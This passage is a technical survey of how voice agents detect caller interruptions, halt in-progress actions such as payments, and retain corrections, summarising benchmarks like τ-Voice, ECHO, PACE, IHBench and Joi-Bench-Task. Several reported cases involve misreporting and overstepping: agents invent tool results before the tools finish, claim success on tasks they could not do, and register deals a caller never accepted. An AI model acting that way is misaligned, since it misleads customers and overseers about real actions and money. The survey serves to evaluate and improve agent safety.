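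*Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between how often a system stops when it should not and how long it takes to stop when it should. It uses SID-Bench, a test by researchers at Alibaba made up of recorded human conversations in Chinese and English, plus clips of noise and near-silence. A plain voice activity detector stopped with no delay but stopped wrongly in 84% of test cases. A conversational system with a different detector took 0.17 seconds and stopped wrongly in 53%. The team then trained a small language model to judge from the sound and the words whether the speaker meant to interrupt, and reported an almost threefold reduction in average penalty time, a score that combines both measures.

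That score penalizes a needless stop by the full planned length of the agent's turn, but a missed interruption only by the seconds of unwanted speech that follow. An agent that talks for two more seconds after "wait" therefore scores better than one that breaks off a ten-second sentence because the caller coughed. This weighting seems right for a chat about films, but a bank may disagree with it, because for a payment it is probably the wrong way round.

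No detector can react instantly and also avoid both missed interruptions and false alarms. An interruption that the caller abandons sounds the same at first as one she carries through, so Jiang and colleagues left abandoned attempts out of their scoring. The strongest of the 14 systems they tested caught 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. False alarms were most common in casual talk, where people murmur most, so a vendor's figure from one kind of call may not apply to another.

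An agent can soften the trade-off by pausing at any voice, then carrying on from the same word if the sound turns out to be "mm-hm." Negi and colleagues describe a system called Voice-Light with this kind of reversible playback. A needless stop then causes a short gap instead of a lost sentence, so the developer can set a low threshold for stopping.

### When the same words mean different things

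Better sound analysis will not always show whether a caller wants the agent to stop. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) points out that an interruption, a backchannel and a remark to somebody else in the room can produce similar patterns of overlapping speech but differ in the speaker's intent. If the bank customer says "okay" while the agent is reading back her payment, she may be encouraging it to continue or trying to interrupt.

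ECHO, a Chinese test introduced in *Same Words, Different Actions* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), measures whether systems can make this distinction. It uses pairs of dialogues in which the user says the same words over the assistant, but the preceding conversation gives them a different meaning. In one dialogue, the user remarks that she has to buy soy sauce while the assistant is already listing groceries that include it, so the assistant should keep talking. In the other, she has just declined to buy anything more, and she makes the same remark when the assistant offers to get ribs anyway. Here the remark is a new request, so the assistant should stop. A system earns a point only if it gets both dialogues right, so one that always stops scores zero even though it handles every interruption correctly.

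Three of the four speech systems came close to doing that. Easy Turn stopped for 98.9% of interruptions but kept talking through only 1.1% of backchannels, and it got none of the 100 interruption-backchannel pairs right. SoulX-Duplug and Lychee-FD each got 4% of pairs right. The fourth system, MiniCPM-o 4.5, got 54% of pairs right, with 63% of interruptions and 66% of backchannels correct. If its two decisions in each pair had been unrelated, it would have got only about 42% of pairs right, so it seems to have made some use of the context. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received a transcript and no audio, got 79%, so the transcript alone is usually enough to decide.

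The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weakest systems. Easy Turn received only the overlapping remark, without the conversation needed to understand it. The voices were synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues emphasized the start of interruptions but not of other remarks, which may have made interruptions easier to detect. Even so, a buyer who saw only Easy Turn's 98.9% score would have thought the system excellent.

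### What current agents do

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) used simulated customers, background noise and varied accents to test three commercial voice models: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Voice Agent.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| Selectivity | 6% | 54% | 57% |
| Interrupt rate | 14% | 21% | 84% |
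| Latency | 0.90 s | 1.14 s | 1.15 s |

Responsiveness averages the share of the customer's turns that got a reply and the share of her interruptions that made the agent stop within two seconds. Selectivity averages how often the agent correctly ignored backchannels, involuntary sounds such as coughs, and speech meant for somebody else. The interrupt rate is the number of times the agent started talking before the customer had finished, divided by the number of her turns. It can exceed 100% because an agent can cut in more than once per turn. Latency averages the time the agent took to reply and the time it took to stop.

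OpenAI's model stopped for almost everything, much like the always-stop policy that ECHO is designed to detect. xAI's model was the most selective about stopping while it was talking, but it cut into the customer's speech almost once per turn. If a customer said "No, wait, the amount is wrong", it might stop after "wait" and then talk over the rest of her sentence. Google's 69% is harder to interpret, because an agent that answered 90% of turns but stopped for only 48% of interruptions would get the same average as one with those rates reversed.

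The selectivity score also rests on a debatable rule that the agent should ignore remarks such as "hold on" and "one sec," which the simulated customer addresses to somebody else. In one call, the customer says "Give me a moment," the agent stops and tells her to take her time, and the test records an error. Many banks would prefer that error to an agent that keeps talking.

These models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones have appeared since. Negi and colleagues list results for NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open model published in September, which took its turn after 100% of interruptions and resumed after 93% of backchannels. Those figures come from a different test, so they do not show that it would beat the three models above. Callers also cannot interrupt it while it is running a tool, such as when a bank's agent is making a payment.

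Several developers use Full-Duplex-Bench, a test series begun in 2025. According to *EchoChain* (2026), the first version covers pauses, backchannels, ordinary changes of turn and interruptions, and version 1.5 adds controlled kinds of overlap. Both evaluate when a model yields and resumes, but not whether its next reply takes account of what the user said. In results that Chen and colleagues compiled for the first version, the French model Moshi took its turn after every interruption, in about a quarter of a second, but it also started talking during 98% of the pauses in which it should have waited. The better of the two TASTE2 models took 0.06 seconds to respond to an interruption, excluding any delay from the connection to the user. In a separate measurement of ordinary replies, users of the finished VoiceBot waited an average of 2.7 seconds for the first sound.

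### Measuring silence from the caller's side

The freight experiment of November 2026 avoided this problem by measuring from outside the agent. Popoca Moran and colleagues, who work for a freight technology company, wrote a program that played a carrier's recorded lines and listened to the agent's replies. In 15 calls per system, after the agent had talked for a second without pausing, the program played an interrupting question (such as whether the price included tolls), a backchannel, or nothing. The silent controls showed how often the agent would have paused anyway. The agent counted as having stopped if it fell silent within three seconds and stayed silent for at least 0.7 seconds.

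| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 344 ms | 878 ms | 1,242 ms |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Registered a deal the carrier had not accepted | 5 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

All three systems nearly always stopped for a real interruption. Their stopping times can't be compared fairly, because Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program while the other two sent their audio over the internet. None of the audio crossed the telephone network, so real callers would wait longer for the agent to stop.

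GPT-Live stopped for 69% of backchannels, but it also paused in 45% of the control cases, in which nobody had spoken, because it leaves gaps of about a second in its own speech. The difference was not statistically significant. Some of its 25 apparent stops for an interruption may also have been pauses it would have made anyway.

After a needless stop, the two cascades were silent for a median of 2.1 and 3.3 seconds and usually did not resume the sentence where they had stopped. Pipecat's agent treated the backchannel as an answer in 10 of 26 cases. To see what this led to, the researchers checked what the carrier had said just before each deal. They counted a deal as accepted only if he had spoken a line that accepted the offer. They did not count an "ok" murmured while the agent was talking, or a fragment of a longer line that was not an acceptance as a whole.

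In one Pipecat call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent had got as far as "I can raise the offer to sixteen" when the carrier said "Ok." The agent stopped speaking, registered a deal at 16,500 and hung up. It never asked aloud whether he agreed, although the call's log contained the question as if he had heard it. The team proposes that, before registering a deal, the software should check that the carrier heard the whole amount and accepted it with more than a backchannel. This remedy does not depend on the exact rates, which come from a test in which one researcher recorded all the carrier's lines and judged the agents' responses.

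Both frameworks also offer a setting that keeps the agent talking until the caller has said a minimum number of words. The researchers did not test it, but they point out that it would make the agent ignore a one-word "no". The agent would also ignore the bank customer's "wait".

### Callers whom detectors serve worst

An interruption threshold that suits the average caller can fail the same person on every call. Someone with Parkinson's disease may speak too softly to cross it. A person who stammers may need a second or more to say "wait," and a detector that requires a clear word could miss it. Someone with a chronic cough or vocal tics may never hear a full sentence from an agent that stops at every sound.

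Noise makes both errors more common. SID-Bench includes clips of rain, typing and near-silence that contain no speech. On these clips, the plain voice activity detector stopped the agent in 39% of cases, and the other system's detector did so in 15%. If an operator raises the threshold to cope with street noise, quiet callers will find it harder to interrupt.

Accents probably affect a detector that responds only to sound less than one that interprets words. Ray and colleagues found that accented voices cut the share of retail tasks that xAI's model completed from 48% to 30%, while the share for Google's model barely changed. The study used synthetic accents and measured task completion, not interruptions. Detectors that interpret words should cause fewer needless stops overall, but this result suggests they may also make it harder for callers whose words they misrecognize to interrupt the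 agent.

There is little evidence on such callers. These tests mostly use synthetic speech, paid recordings and one researcher with a headset. A clinic or benefits office, whose callers are more likely than most to be ill, old or distressed, would have to run its own test with people like them.

### A stop that does not depend on the model

An operator can also let callers silence the agent without involving the model, most simply by pressing a key on the keypad. The telephone network carries the key press as a tone or a coded event, which software can recognize far more reliably than a word. The operator's call-handling software can then mute the agent. Because a key press skips echo removal, speech detection and classification, it would take about 240 milliseconds instead of 610 in the delay budget above, plus the time the caller needs to find the key. It would work on a noisy line and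 for a caller who stammers. It would also work with GPT-Live, which gives developers no settings for interruptions, and with a model that ignores speech while a tool is running.

A spoken "stop" can work similarly if a small separate recognizer listens for a few fixed words whenever the agent is talking. The recognizer would make mistakes, because people also say "stop" and "wait" to children and dogs. Customers also call banks to stop a check, but they would mostly say so when the agent was silent and the recognizer was off. A false match would cause only a brief pause if the word does nothing except silence the agent.

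Neither a stop key nor a list of stop words can replace ordinary barge-in. Callers forget which key to press, people who are driving should not look for it, and some callers cannot press keys at all. No list will cover everything an alarmed customer might say in every language, and each addition produces more false matches. An agent that always obeyed "hold on" would also get a lower selectivity score on τ-Voice.

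A stop key and a spoken stop word should both work regardless of what the model decides, at least on lines where the agent can move money or change a medical appointment. This may cause an occasional pause, but it gives the caller a control that does not depend on how well a model judges her intent. Neither would cancel a payment already under way, so the agent should not imply that the payment has been cancelled. An inspector could test the key by pressing it at random moments, including while a tool is running, and measuring from the caller's end of the line how long the agent takes to go silent.

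## Does stopping the speech also stop the action?

Stopping the speech often does not stop the action. When a customer says "No, wait" and her bank's voice agent stops talking, her $480 payment to her landlord may already be on its way. The model's record of the call may also contain sentences she never heard because she interrupted, which can lead it to misinterpret what she says next.

### What the customer had heard

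Voice agents generate speech faster than they play it, so the history that the model works from may contain four sentences while the caller is still listening to the first. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that offers to book 10am. The caller hears the offer and says "OK", but by then the model has changed it to 2pm in a sentence that has not yet played. Although the recognizer hears "OK" correctly, the model treats it as accepting the later offer, and the agent books 2pm.

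PACE is software from Alibaba that sits between the caller's device and the voice model. It keeps an output ledger with one entry for each of the agent's turns. The entry holds a copy of the audio, the text if the model supplies any, and the number of audio samples played so far. With every 100 milliseconds of microphone sound, the caller's device sends an acknowledgement that identifies the turn it is playing and the sample it has reached. At 24,000 samples per second, a count of 72,000 means that the device has played three seconds of the turn. The last sample played is the playback boundary. The caller cannot have heard anything beyond it, though she may not have listened to everything before it.

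When the caller interrupts, PACE takes the sample count that arrived with the first sound of her speech. Words that play while the system is still deciding whether she is interrupting therefore do not count as heard. PACE then does the following:

1. It closes a gate, so that the caller's new speech waits.
2. It cancels the model's reply and blocks any output that still arrives.
3. It tells the caller's device to delete the audio beyond the boundary.
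4. It sends the model up to five seconds of the audio that the device played, followed by a recorded sentence explaining that this is what the caller had heard.
5. It releases her waiting speech and reopens the gate.

The order matters because the model would otherwise receive her question before the audio that gives it its meaning.

Replaying audio is a workaround for speech-to-speech models that offer no other way to change their history. In a cascade, software can cut the text directly. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) describes a cascade that adds the agent's words to its history only after the caller's browser confirms that it played them. With the truncation command in OpenAI's Realtime API, a developer gives a position in milliseconds and the server deletes the audio and transcript after it. An ordinary telephone doesn't confirm what it has played, so a bank would have to estimate where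 to cut from what its telephone provider has played, allowing for the delay on the line.

PACE's design is stricter about irreversible actions. The tool call must wait until the caller has heard the proposal behind it. A proposal counts as heard only if its end, plus a margin for timing errors, falls before the playback boundary. Suppose "$480 to your landlord" ends 4.2 seconds into the agent's turn and the margin is 0.1 seconds. If the customer says "yes" at 4.0 seconds, the payment must wait for another confirmation. If the software cannot match the audio to the words, it cannot tell where a proposal ends, so it must ask for explicit confirmation every time.

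Wang and colleagues tested PACE on 108 cases in which a synthetic caller interrupts a spoken list to hear more about "this one", move to the next item, or have the agent repeat itself. A system that only canceled the reply chose the right item in 27 cases (25.0%), while PACE did so in 104 (96.3%). On a separate set of 200 interruptions, PACE added an average of 59 milliseconds to the reply. Replaying ten seconds of audio instead of five reduced the number of cases PACE got right to 71, probably because the longer clip contained several items that the caller could have meant.

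The test covered one model and no tools. The prototype could not match audio to words, so the rule about irreversible actions is a sensible but untested design. The test also compared PACE only with plain cancellation, so a bank that already uses OpenAI's truncation might gain less from PACE.

Commercial agents do lose track of what callers have heard. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user interrupted five agents with a question while they read out a five-item report. OpenAI's GPT-Live left out 7% of the items overall, but the other four left out between 40% and 80%. Some of them often failed to return to the report. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live returned to it in 70% of cases but still left out 66% of the items overall, so it often resumed in the wrong place or stopped early.

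### Where the payment is when she speaks

The bank's agent may have sent its tool call while it was still reading the payment back to the customer, because the model finished generating the words seconds before the customer heard them. If so, whether the customer's "No, wait" can still stop the payment depends on the payment software.

In the invented delay budget for "wait", the agent's software recognizes the interruption 450 milliseconds after the customer starts speaking. Suppose a request to hold the payment reaches the payment software 50 milliseconds later. Suppose also that the payment software takes 300 milliseconds to check a new payment, then keeps it for 1,500 milliseconds before sending the money, and that the bank can still cancel the payment during those 1,500 milliseconds. The table shows three possible outcomes, with times counted from when the customer starts to say "No,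 wait".

| | Not yet sent | Sent but cancelable | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the tool call | Due at +700 ms | −400 ms | −2,000 ms |
| Money leaves the bank | Due at +2,500 ms | Due at +1,400 ms | −200 ms |
| When the hold arrives, at +500 ms | There is nothing to hold | 900 ms remain | The money left 700 ms ago |
| What the system should do | Block the tool call until she explains | Hold the payment and wait for the payment software to confirm | Look up the payment, record her objection and offer to request a refund |
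| What the agent should tell her | "I haven't sent anything yet. What would you like to change?" | "I'm trying to stop it." After confirmation: "It's on hold, and no money has left your account." | "That payment has already gone. I can ask for it back, but I can't promise you'll get it." |

A hold is better than an immediate cancellation because the customer may still want to pay. If the payment software can only cancel, the bank should cancel. If she did want the payment, she can set it up again in a few seconds, while an unwanted payment could cost her $480.

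In a case between the last two columns, she objects before the money leaves, but the bank is too slow to stop it. If the agent had sent its tool call at −1,500 milliseconds, the money would have left at +300, after she began to object but 200 milliseconds before the hold arrived. The agent should still tell her that the payment has gone, and the bank should keep a record of when she spoke, since this may decide who bears the loss.

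### Giving her more time

A bank could narrow that gap by holding the payment before working out what the caller's sound means, just as Voice-Light reversibly pauses its speech. In the bank call, the software could request a hold as soon as it detects speech, and the hold would arrive at 350 milliseconds instead of 500. A cough would then delay a payment by about a second, which few customers would notice. Braun did not try this with payments. Voice-Light's tools only calculate, tell the time and search the web, and the live evidence comes from three sessions by one operator.

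Confirmation before committing removes more of the risk. The agent prepares the payment but sends it only after the customer agrees, as in the customer-service version of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-Agent. Under PACE's rule, her "yes" would count only if she had heard both the payee and the amount. Confirmation does not help a customer who says "yes" and then realizes she gave the wrong amount.

In her case, the bank needs a delay window, a short period after confirmation when it keeps the payment and can still cancel it. If she takes two seconds to notice the mistake and speak, and the hold takes another half second to arrive, the window has to last more than 2.5 seconds. Until it closes, the agent should tell her that the payment "will go out in a few seconds", not that it has gone. A three-second delay matters little for a rent payment, but an emergency line could not delay sending an ambulance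 in the same way.

Software can also check whether the user has changed their mind just before a tool runs. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, that gives every task a version number. When a background program plans an action, it records the state of the conversation. Before the action runs, the system compares that record with the current conversation and discards the plan if the user has since corrected an order number or withdrawn permission. The team ran 80 scripted conversations three times each, with corrections, cancellations and other changes made while work was under way. Outdated tool actions ran in 72 of the 240 runs without this check and in none with it.

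Those scripts gave Jarvis the meaning of the user's words. In another test, a small decision model had to infer it, which took a median of 0.3 seconds. Jarvis then stopped outdated work before it finished in 150 of 224 replays, but in the other 74 the work finished first. Even a fast, accurate decision can come too late, which is a good reason to have a delay window as well.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

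Sometimes the agent sends a payment request and receives no reply. The request may have failed, or the bank may have paid the landlord and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, the landlord could receive $960.

A request identifier prevents duplicate payments. The agent gives each payment a unique identifier and reuses it on every retry. If the payment software has already handled that identifier, it returns the original receipt instead of paying again. Chen (2026), in *Richard*, built this method into a prototype voice assistant for Android phones. When the assistant sent a duplicate request to a to-do list service, it got back the original receipt. A bank should create a new identifier for each customer instruction. If it derived the identifier from the payee and the amount, it would discard a genuine second payment of $480.

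The identifier also lets the agent find out what happened. Chen's system stores a receipt for each operation and can check it when the outcome is unclear. After a restart, it marks unfinished tasks as interrupted and does not repeat them automatically. The system checks that a record has not changed before writing to it, but somebody else could still change the record between the check and the write. Only the outside service can prevent this, by checking and writing in a single step.

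While the agent is looking up the payment, the honest answer is "I don't know yet whether it went through". Callers may find that alarming, but it is safer than a confident guess. A customer who wrongly believes the bank stopped her payment may spend the money on something else, and one who wrongly believes it went through may miss her rent.

Canceling the task does not reverse a payment that has already been sent. The only remedy is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund or a replacement booking. Compensation can fail, because a landlord may refuse to return the money or a clinic may already have given a canceled appointment to another patient. Before launch, an operator should therefore work out how it would compensate for each action the agent can take, and ask for stronger confirmation where it has no good way to do so.

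### Canceling while the caller is still speaking

To save time, some agents start a tool before the caller has finished her sentence. She may then correct herself, as in "Pay four hundred and eighty, no, four sixty." *RASSG* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when to start such a tool and when to cancel it.

RASSG starts the tool after three successive results from the speech recognizer contain the same details. In the experiments, the recognizer processed the speech about once a second. A small neural network then estimates the probability *p* that those details are wrong or that the speaker will change them. RASSG waits until the last moment at which a cancellation could still take effect, in case the correct details arrive first and it can simply update the call. At that moment, it cancels if

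*C*ₛ × *p* > *C*ₖ + *β* × *g* × (1 − *p*)

Here *C*ₛ is the cost of letting a wrong action through, *C*ₖ is the cost of canceling, *g* is the seconds of work lost by canceling, and *β* is the cost of each second of delay. The left side is the expected harm from carrying on, and the right side is the total cost of canceling, including the time wasted if the details were correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong payment means a loss of 100 units, canceling means a loss of 2, and the tool has done three seconds of work worth 1 unit each. RASSG would cancel if *p* were above about 5%. For a balance inquiry, where a wrong action might mean a loss of only 3 units, it would cancel only if *p* were above about 83%.

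Hu and Wang measured how often an action with outdated or wrong details went past the point where the system could cancel it. They compared RASSG with waiting for the end of the speech and with LocalAgreement-2, which starts the tool after two matching results. The first set has 1,200 synthetic recordings, and the speaker corrects herself in each one. FDB-v3 contains recordings of real people making requests with natural hesitations, and Audio2Tool contributed spoken corrections.

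| | Wrong actions, synthetic set | Wrong actions, FDB-v3 | Wrong actions, Audio2Tool | Mean delay, synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the speech | 0.58% | 40.00% | 52.73% | 8.7 s |
| LocalAgreement-2 | 50.00% | 65.00% | 62.91% | 4.0 s |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 57.00% | 54.65% | 3.7 s |

On the synthetic recordings, cancellation accounted for nearly all of the difference. Removing the decision to cancel while keeping the same starting rule raised the rate from 3.15% to 49.92%.

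The results on the two public sets are much worse, largely because the software misinterpreted the requests. In 70% of RASSG's failures on FDB-v3 and 96% of those on Audio2Tool, the final interpretation was wrong, and waiting for the end of the speech also failed. But RASSG also let a wrong action through in 32% of the FDB-v3 recordings that the software eventually interpreted correctly.

Waiting produced the fewest wrong actions on all three sets, so a bank should wait before making payments, even if this delays the customer by five seconds. RASSG makes more sense for actions where a mistake does little harm, such as looking up a balance or briefly reserving an appointment slot. The experiment used simulated tools and gave RASSG the exact deadline for canceling each one. Real services may not publish such a deadline, or may not keep to it.

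### What current agents do with a withdrawn request

With some voice agents, the caller cannot ask to cancel an action while it is being carried out. NVIDIA's open voice model, for example, plays a preset message while it runs a tool and cannot be interrupted until the tool has finished. This may be because the training examples replaced the user's audio with silence during tool calls. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (Balam, Bartley and colleagues, 2026) describes this training method and lists interruptible tools as future work. Until the model supports them, a bank that used it for payments would need a separate control, such as a stop key, that reaches the payment software directly.

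Other systems accept a caller's request to cancel a task but cannot guarantee that the task will stop. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* describes a separate cancel command that works only if the program running the task supports cancellation.

One way to connect such a program is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents from different companies can give each other tasks. A2A includes a request to cancel a task, but the receiving agent only has to try. It returns an error if the task has already finished or has reached a stage where it can't be canceled. A voice agent that tells the customer "I've canceled it" as soon as it sends the request may therefore be wrong. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a related system in which a cancellation needs an explicit command and then confirmation from the program doing the work. Similarly, when a task starts, an "accepted"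 message means only that the program has received the request, and the work may not have begun.

*Joi-Bench-Task*, from November 2026, tested how five commercial agents respond when a user changes her requests while tools are running. The simulated user made five requests at once, and the tools took between 5 and 60 seconds to finish. She then withdrew one request, asked for one result first or added a sixth request. Each agent was tested on 20 cases of each kind of change.

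| | Left out the withdrawn result | Gave the priority result first | Reported the added result | Reported all four remaining results after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live 1.0 | 40% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 95% | 10% | 95% | 85% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85% | 35% | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

No agent did well on everything. GPT-Live, the best at resuming after an interruption, still announced the withdrawn result in 12 of 20 cases. Gemini usually left it out, but in half the cases it failed to report everything else the user had asked for. Each figure is based on 20 cases, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

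He and colleagues also found that after a request changed, Grok and Gemini sometimes made up results for other tools, in some cases before those tools had finished. A bank's voice agent that did this could tell a customer that her payment had gone through while it was still pending.

The withdrawal scores do not show whether any action stopped. An agent passed if it did not announce the withdrawn result, and the tools were mock functions that changed nothing real. An agent that let the $480 go through and never mentioned it would have passed. Negi and colleagues recommend that evaluators interrupt a tool call in progress, then check whether the action finished, whether the system canceled it and whether the agent reported the outcome correctly.

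## Can a caller correct the agent, and does the correction last?

A caller who interrupts may want to change a request rather than withdraw it. Suppose the bank has put the customer's $480 payment on hold, and she says, "It should be four hundred and sixty." The wrong amount may already be in the agent's task state (what it has established, requested and done so far), in the held payment and in a note for whoever answers her next call. Her correction lasts only if the new amount replaces the old one everywhere somebody will use it again.

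### Four kinds of correction

The fix depends on where the error came from. The agent may have heard $480 when the customer said $460, or she may have said $480 and then changed her mind. The agent may have told her something false, such as that the payment is free when it carries a fee. Or the bank's records may already contain the error, such as a wrong email address saved from an earlier call.

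| | Transcript | Task state | External state | Later calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misheard a word | Add the right word and keep the wrong one visible | Replace the value | Fix whatever the agent did with the wrong value | Correct any note that contains it |
| The caller changed her mind | Leave it, because it is accurate | Replace the value | Change or reverse the action | Use only the new value |
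| The agent said something false | Leave it, because she did hear it | Mark the statement as false | Nothing, unless someone acted on it | Note that the bank has corrected it |
| The bank saved a wrong entry | Leave it | Load the amended entry | Amend the entry and its copies | Make sure the next agent sees the new value |

A caller who tells a bank's voice agent "four sixty, not four eighty" may be correcting a mishearing or changing her mind. The agent can treat both the same way during the call, but the difference matters in a dispute because a mishearing is the bank's mistake. The log should therefore contain her words, not the agent's guess that she "changed the amount".

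False statements by the agent are the hardest errors to correct because the caller may have no reason to doubt them. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), which describes repairs to the software around a voice agent, lists a fault in which the agent reported success on a task it could not carry out. A customer who hears that her payment has gone through will not object, so the bank has to notice the mistake and tell her.

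### What the agent says after it stops

Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, tested what voice models say after an interruption. They generated 45 synthetic conversations in ten business domains, including financial services, healthcare and government. In each one, the agent works through a fixed procedure and the caller cuts in mid-sentence. The 428 interruptions are of six types:

- 105 in which the caller resists or challenges the agent
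- 84 in which she wants to hurry it along
- 81 relevant remarks or questions
- 73 changes of topic
- 60 backchannels
- 25 corrections of something she said earlier

Each model received the conversation up to the interruption and generated the next reply. The language model GPT-5.4-mini then judged the replies on two measures. *Task fulfillment* is how often the judge preferred the model's reply to one from the older GPT-4o Audio as a step toward the agent's next goal, so 50% means the two are equal. Each interruption had two to four written criteria, and *recovery quality* is the share of replies that met all of them. After a correction, the agent has to accept the new value without arguing, use it and carry on with the procedure.

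The team tested 27 model configurations, 17 closed and 10 with open weights. The table shows six of them and also lists recovery quality separately for corrections and backchannels.

| | Task fulfillment | Recovery quality | Corrections only | Backchannels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 (medium reasoning) | 73% | 62% | 73% | 19% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 65% | 66% | 68% | 13% |
| GPT Realtime | 60% | 68% | 72% | 31% |
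| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 59% | 70% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 65% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (open) | 30% | 68% | 55% | 46% |

GPT Realtime 2 had the highest task fulfillment and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest recovery quality. The models differed most after backchannels such as "mm-hm", when the agent should continue its sentence from where it broke off. Gemini 2.5 did so in 62% to 68% of cases, the newer Gemini 3.x in 13% to 32%, and OpenAI's GPT audio models in 7% to 31%. The GPT models tended to restart the sentence, comment on the "mm-hm" or say something new.

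Stopping is a separate skill from recovering, for which the agent has to track how much the caller heard, what she changed and which step of the procedure comes next. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 stopped for nearly every sound in the τ-Voice test by Ray and colleagues, but on IHBench it continued properly after only 13% of backchannels, the short sounds people make to show they are listening. A customer who murmurs "mm-hm" while this model reads out her payment would probably interrupt it by accident and then hear the sentence again.

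On corrections, the closed models passed 52% to 76% of the time and the open models 28% to 55%. With only 25 cases, each model's score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the test cannot rank the closed models on this skill. Corrections make up just 6% of the interruptions, so the overall score is a poor guide for a bank whose callers mostly correct amounts and addresses.

The test barely covers false statements by the agent. When a caller challenges something the agent has said, the test generally requires the agent to calm her down and offer alternatives. An agent that did this politely could pass without checking its facts.

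Using a model as the judge seems to have done limited harm to the results. A second judge, from Google, ranked the models almost identically, which suggests that OpenAI's judge did not favor OpenAI's models. OpenAI's judge agreed with human raters on 75% of task fulfillment decisions and 71% of recovery decisions, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Because raters disagreed with about a quarter of the judge's decisions, the scores are better for comparing models than for certifying one agent.

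The synthetic conversations are a bigger limitation. They are in English, a language model wrote the callers' lines, and the callers cannot react when the agent recovers badly. The models also received a history that ended exactly where the caller interrupted, whereas a live system has to work out that point from the playback boundary. The judge read only the text of one reply, so an agent that said "Got it, four hundred and sixty" would pass even if it then sent $480.

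### Whether the new value replaces the old one

*EchoChain*, from the data-labeling company Labelbox, tests for this kind of failure in the agent's reasoning. A simulated user interrupts the assistant a fixed time after it starts speaking and gives new information that changes the task, such as a lower budget. Human reviewers then check the rest of the answer against criteria written for that conversation. In 200 interrupted conversations, xAI's Grok Voice Agent met every criterion 48.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-realtime 45.0%, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash 16.5%. A related Gemini 2.5 model had the best recovery quality on IHBench, so doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other.

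The failures fell into three main groups. In "contextual inertia", the assistant acknowledges the change and carries on as before. One assistant agreed to avoid caffeine and then recommended a drink that contained it. In "interruption amnesia", the assistant drops an earlier condition. In the bank call, it might change the amount to $460 but lose the customer's instruction to pay from her savings account. In "objective displacement", the assistant deals with the interruption and abandons the original task, so it might discuss the new amount and never make the payment.

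Labelbox repeated 48 of the conversations without the interruption, giving the models the same information after they had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Interruptions therefore caused many of the errors, but more than half would probably have happened anyway. The pass rates are also likely to be lower than in ordinary use, because the test included only conversations in which an automated classifier had flagged a failure.

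Neither test used tools. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, and it is the source of the FDB-v3 recordings on which the RASSG cancellation method did badly. It has 100 spoken requests recorded by 12 people, and 21 of the requests contain a self-correction, such as a new destination. The agents had to call the right mock tools with the right details. On the self-corrections, GPT-Realtime passed 58.8%, Gemini Live 2.5 47.1%, Gemini Live 3.1 and Ultravox 35.3% each, Grok 29.4%, and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesizer 17.6%. These scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that only 17 recordings counted and that each was worth about six points.

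When a traveler changed his request from Rome to Milan and from June 1 to June 3, two of the systems still searched for Rome. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2.3 seconds before he had finished speaking. The cascade's recognizer had finalized the first part of the sentence, and the correction never reached the language model. GPT-Realtime got both details right. It passed 60.0% of requests overall and did no worse on self-corrections than on other requests. The cascade passed 45.0% overall and was particularly weak on corrections. Although a cascade's text is easier to inspect, an operator should check that the recognizer can still revise it.

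A caller may also correct a detail early in the call and need the agent to remember the correction ten minutes later. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DuplexLedger* with 1,094 synthetic sessions in English and Chinese. The user states facts, revises some of them, and makes remarks that the system should not store, such as speech to somebody else. Later in the session, the user asks for the latest values. Of five open full-duplex models, Lychee-FD answered 25.5% of these questions correctly and the other four between 2.2% and 11.6%. None of the five included more than about 2% of the facts in a final summary. Lychee-FD was also the best at stopping when interrupted, and stopped within 0.8 seconds after 90% of interruptions.

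Few of the wrong answers contained the old value. Most gave neither the old nor the new value, so the test measures poor memory as much as failed correction. The scoring program used strict word matching and may have rejected some acceptable answers.

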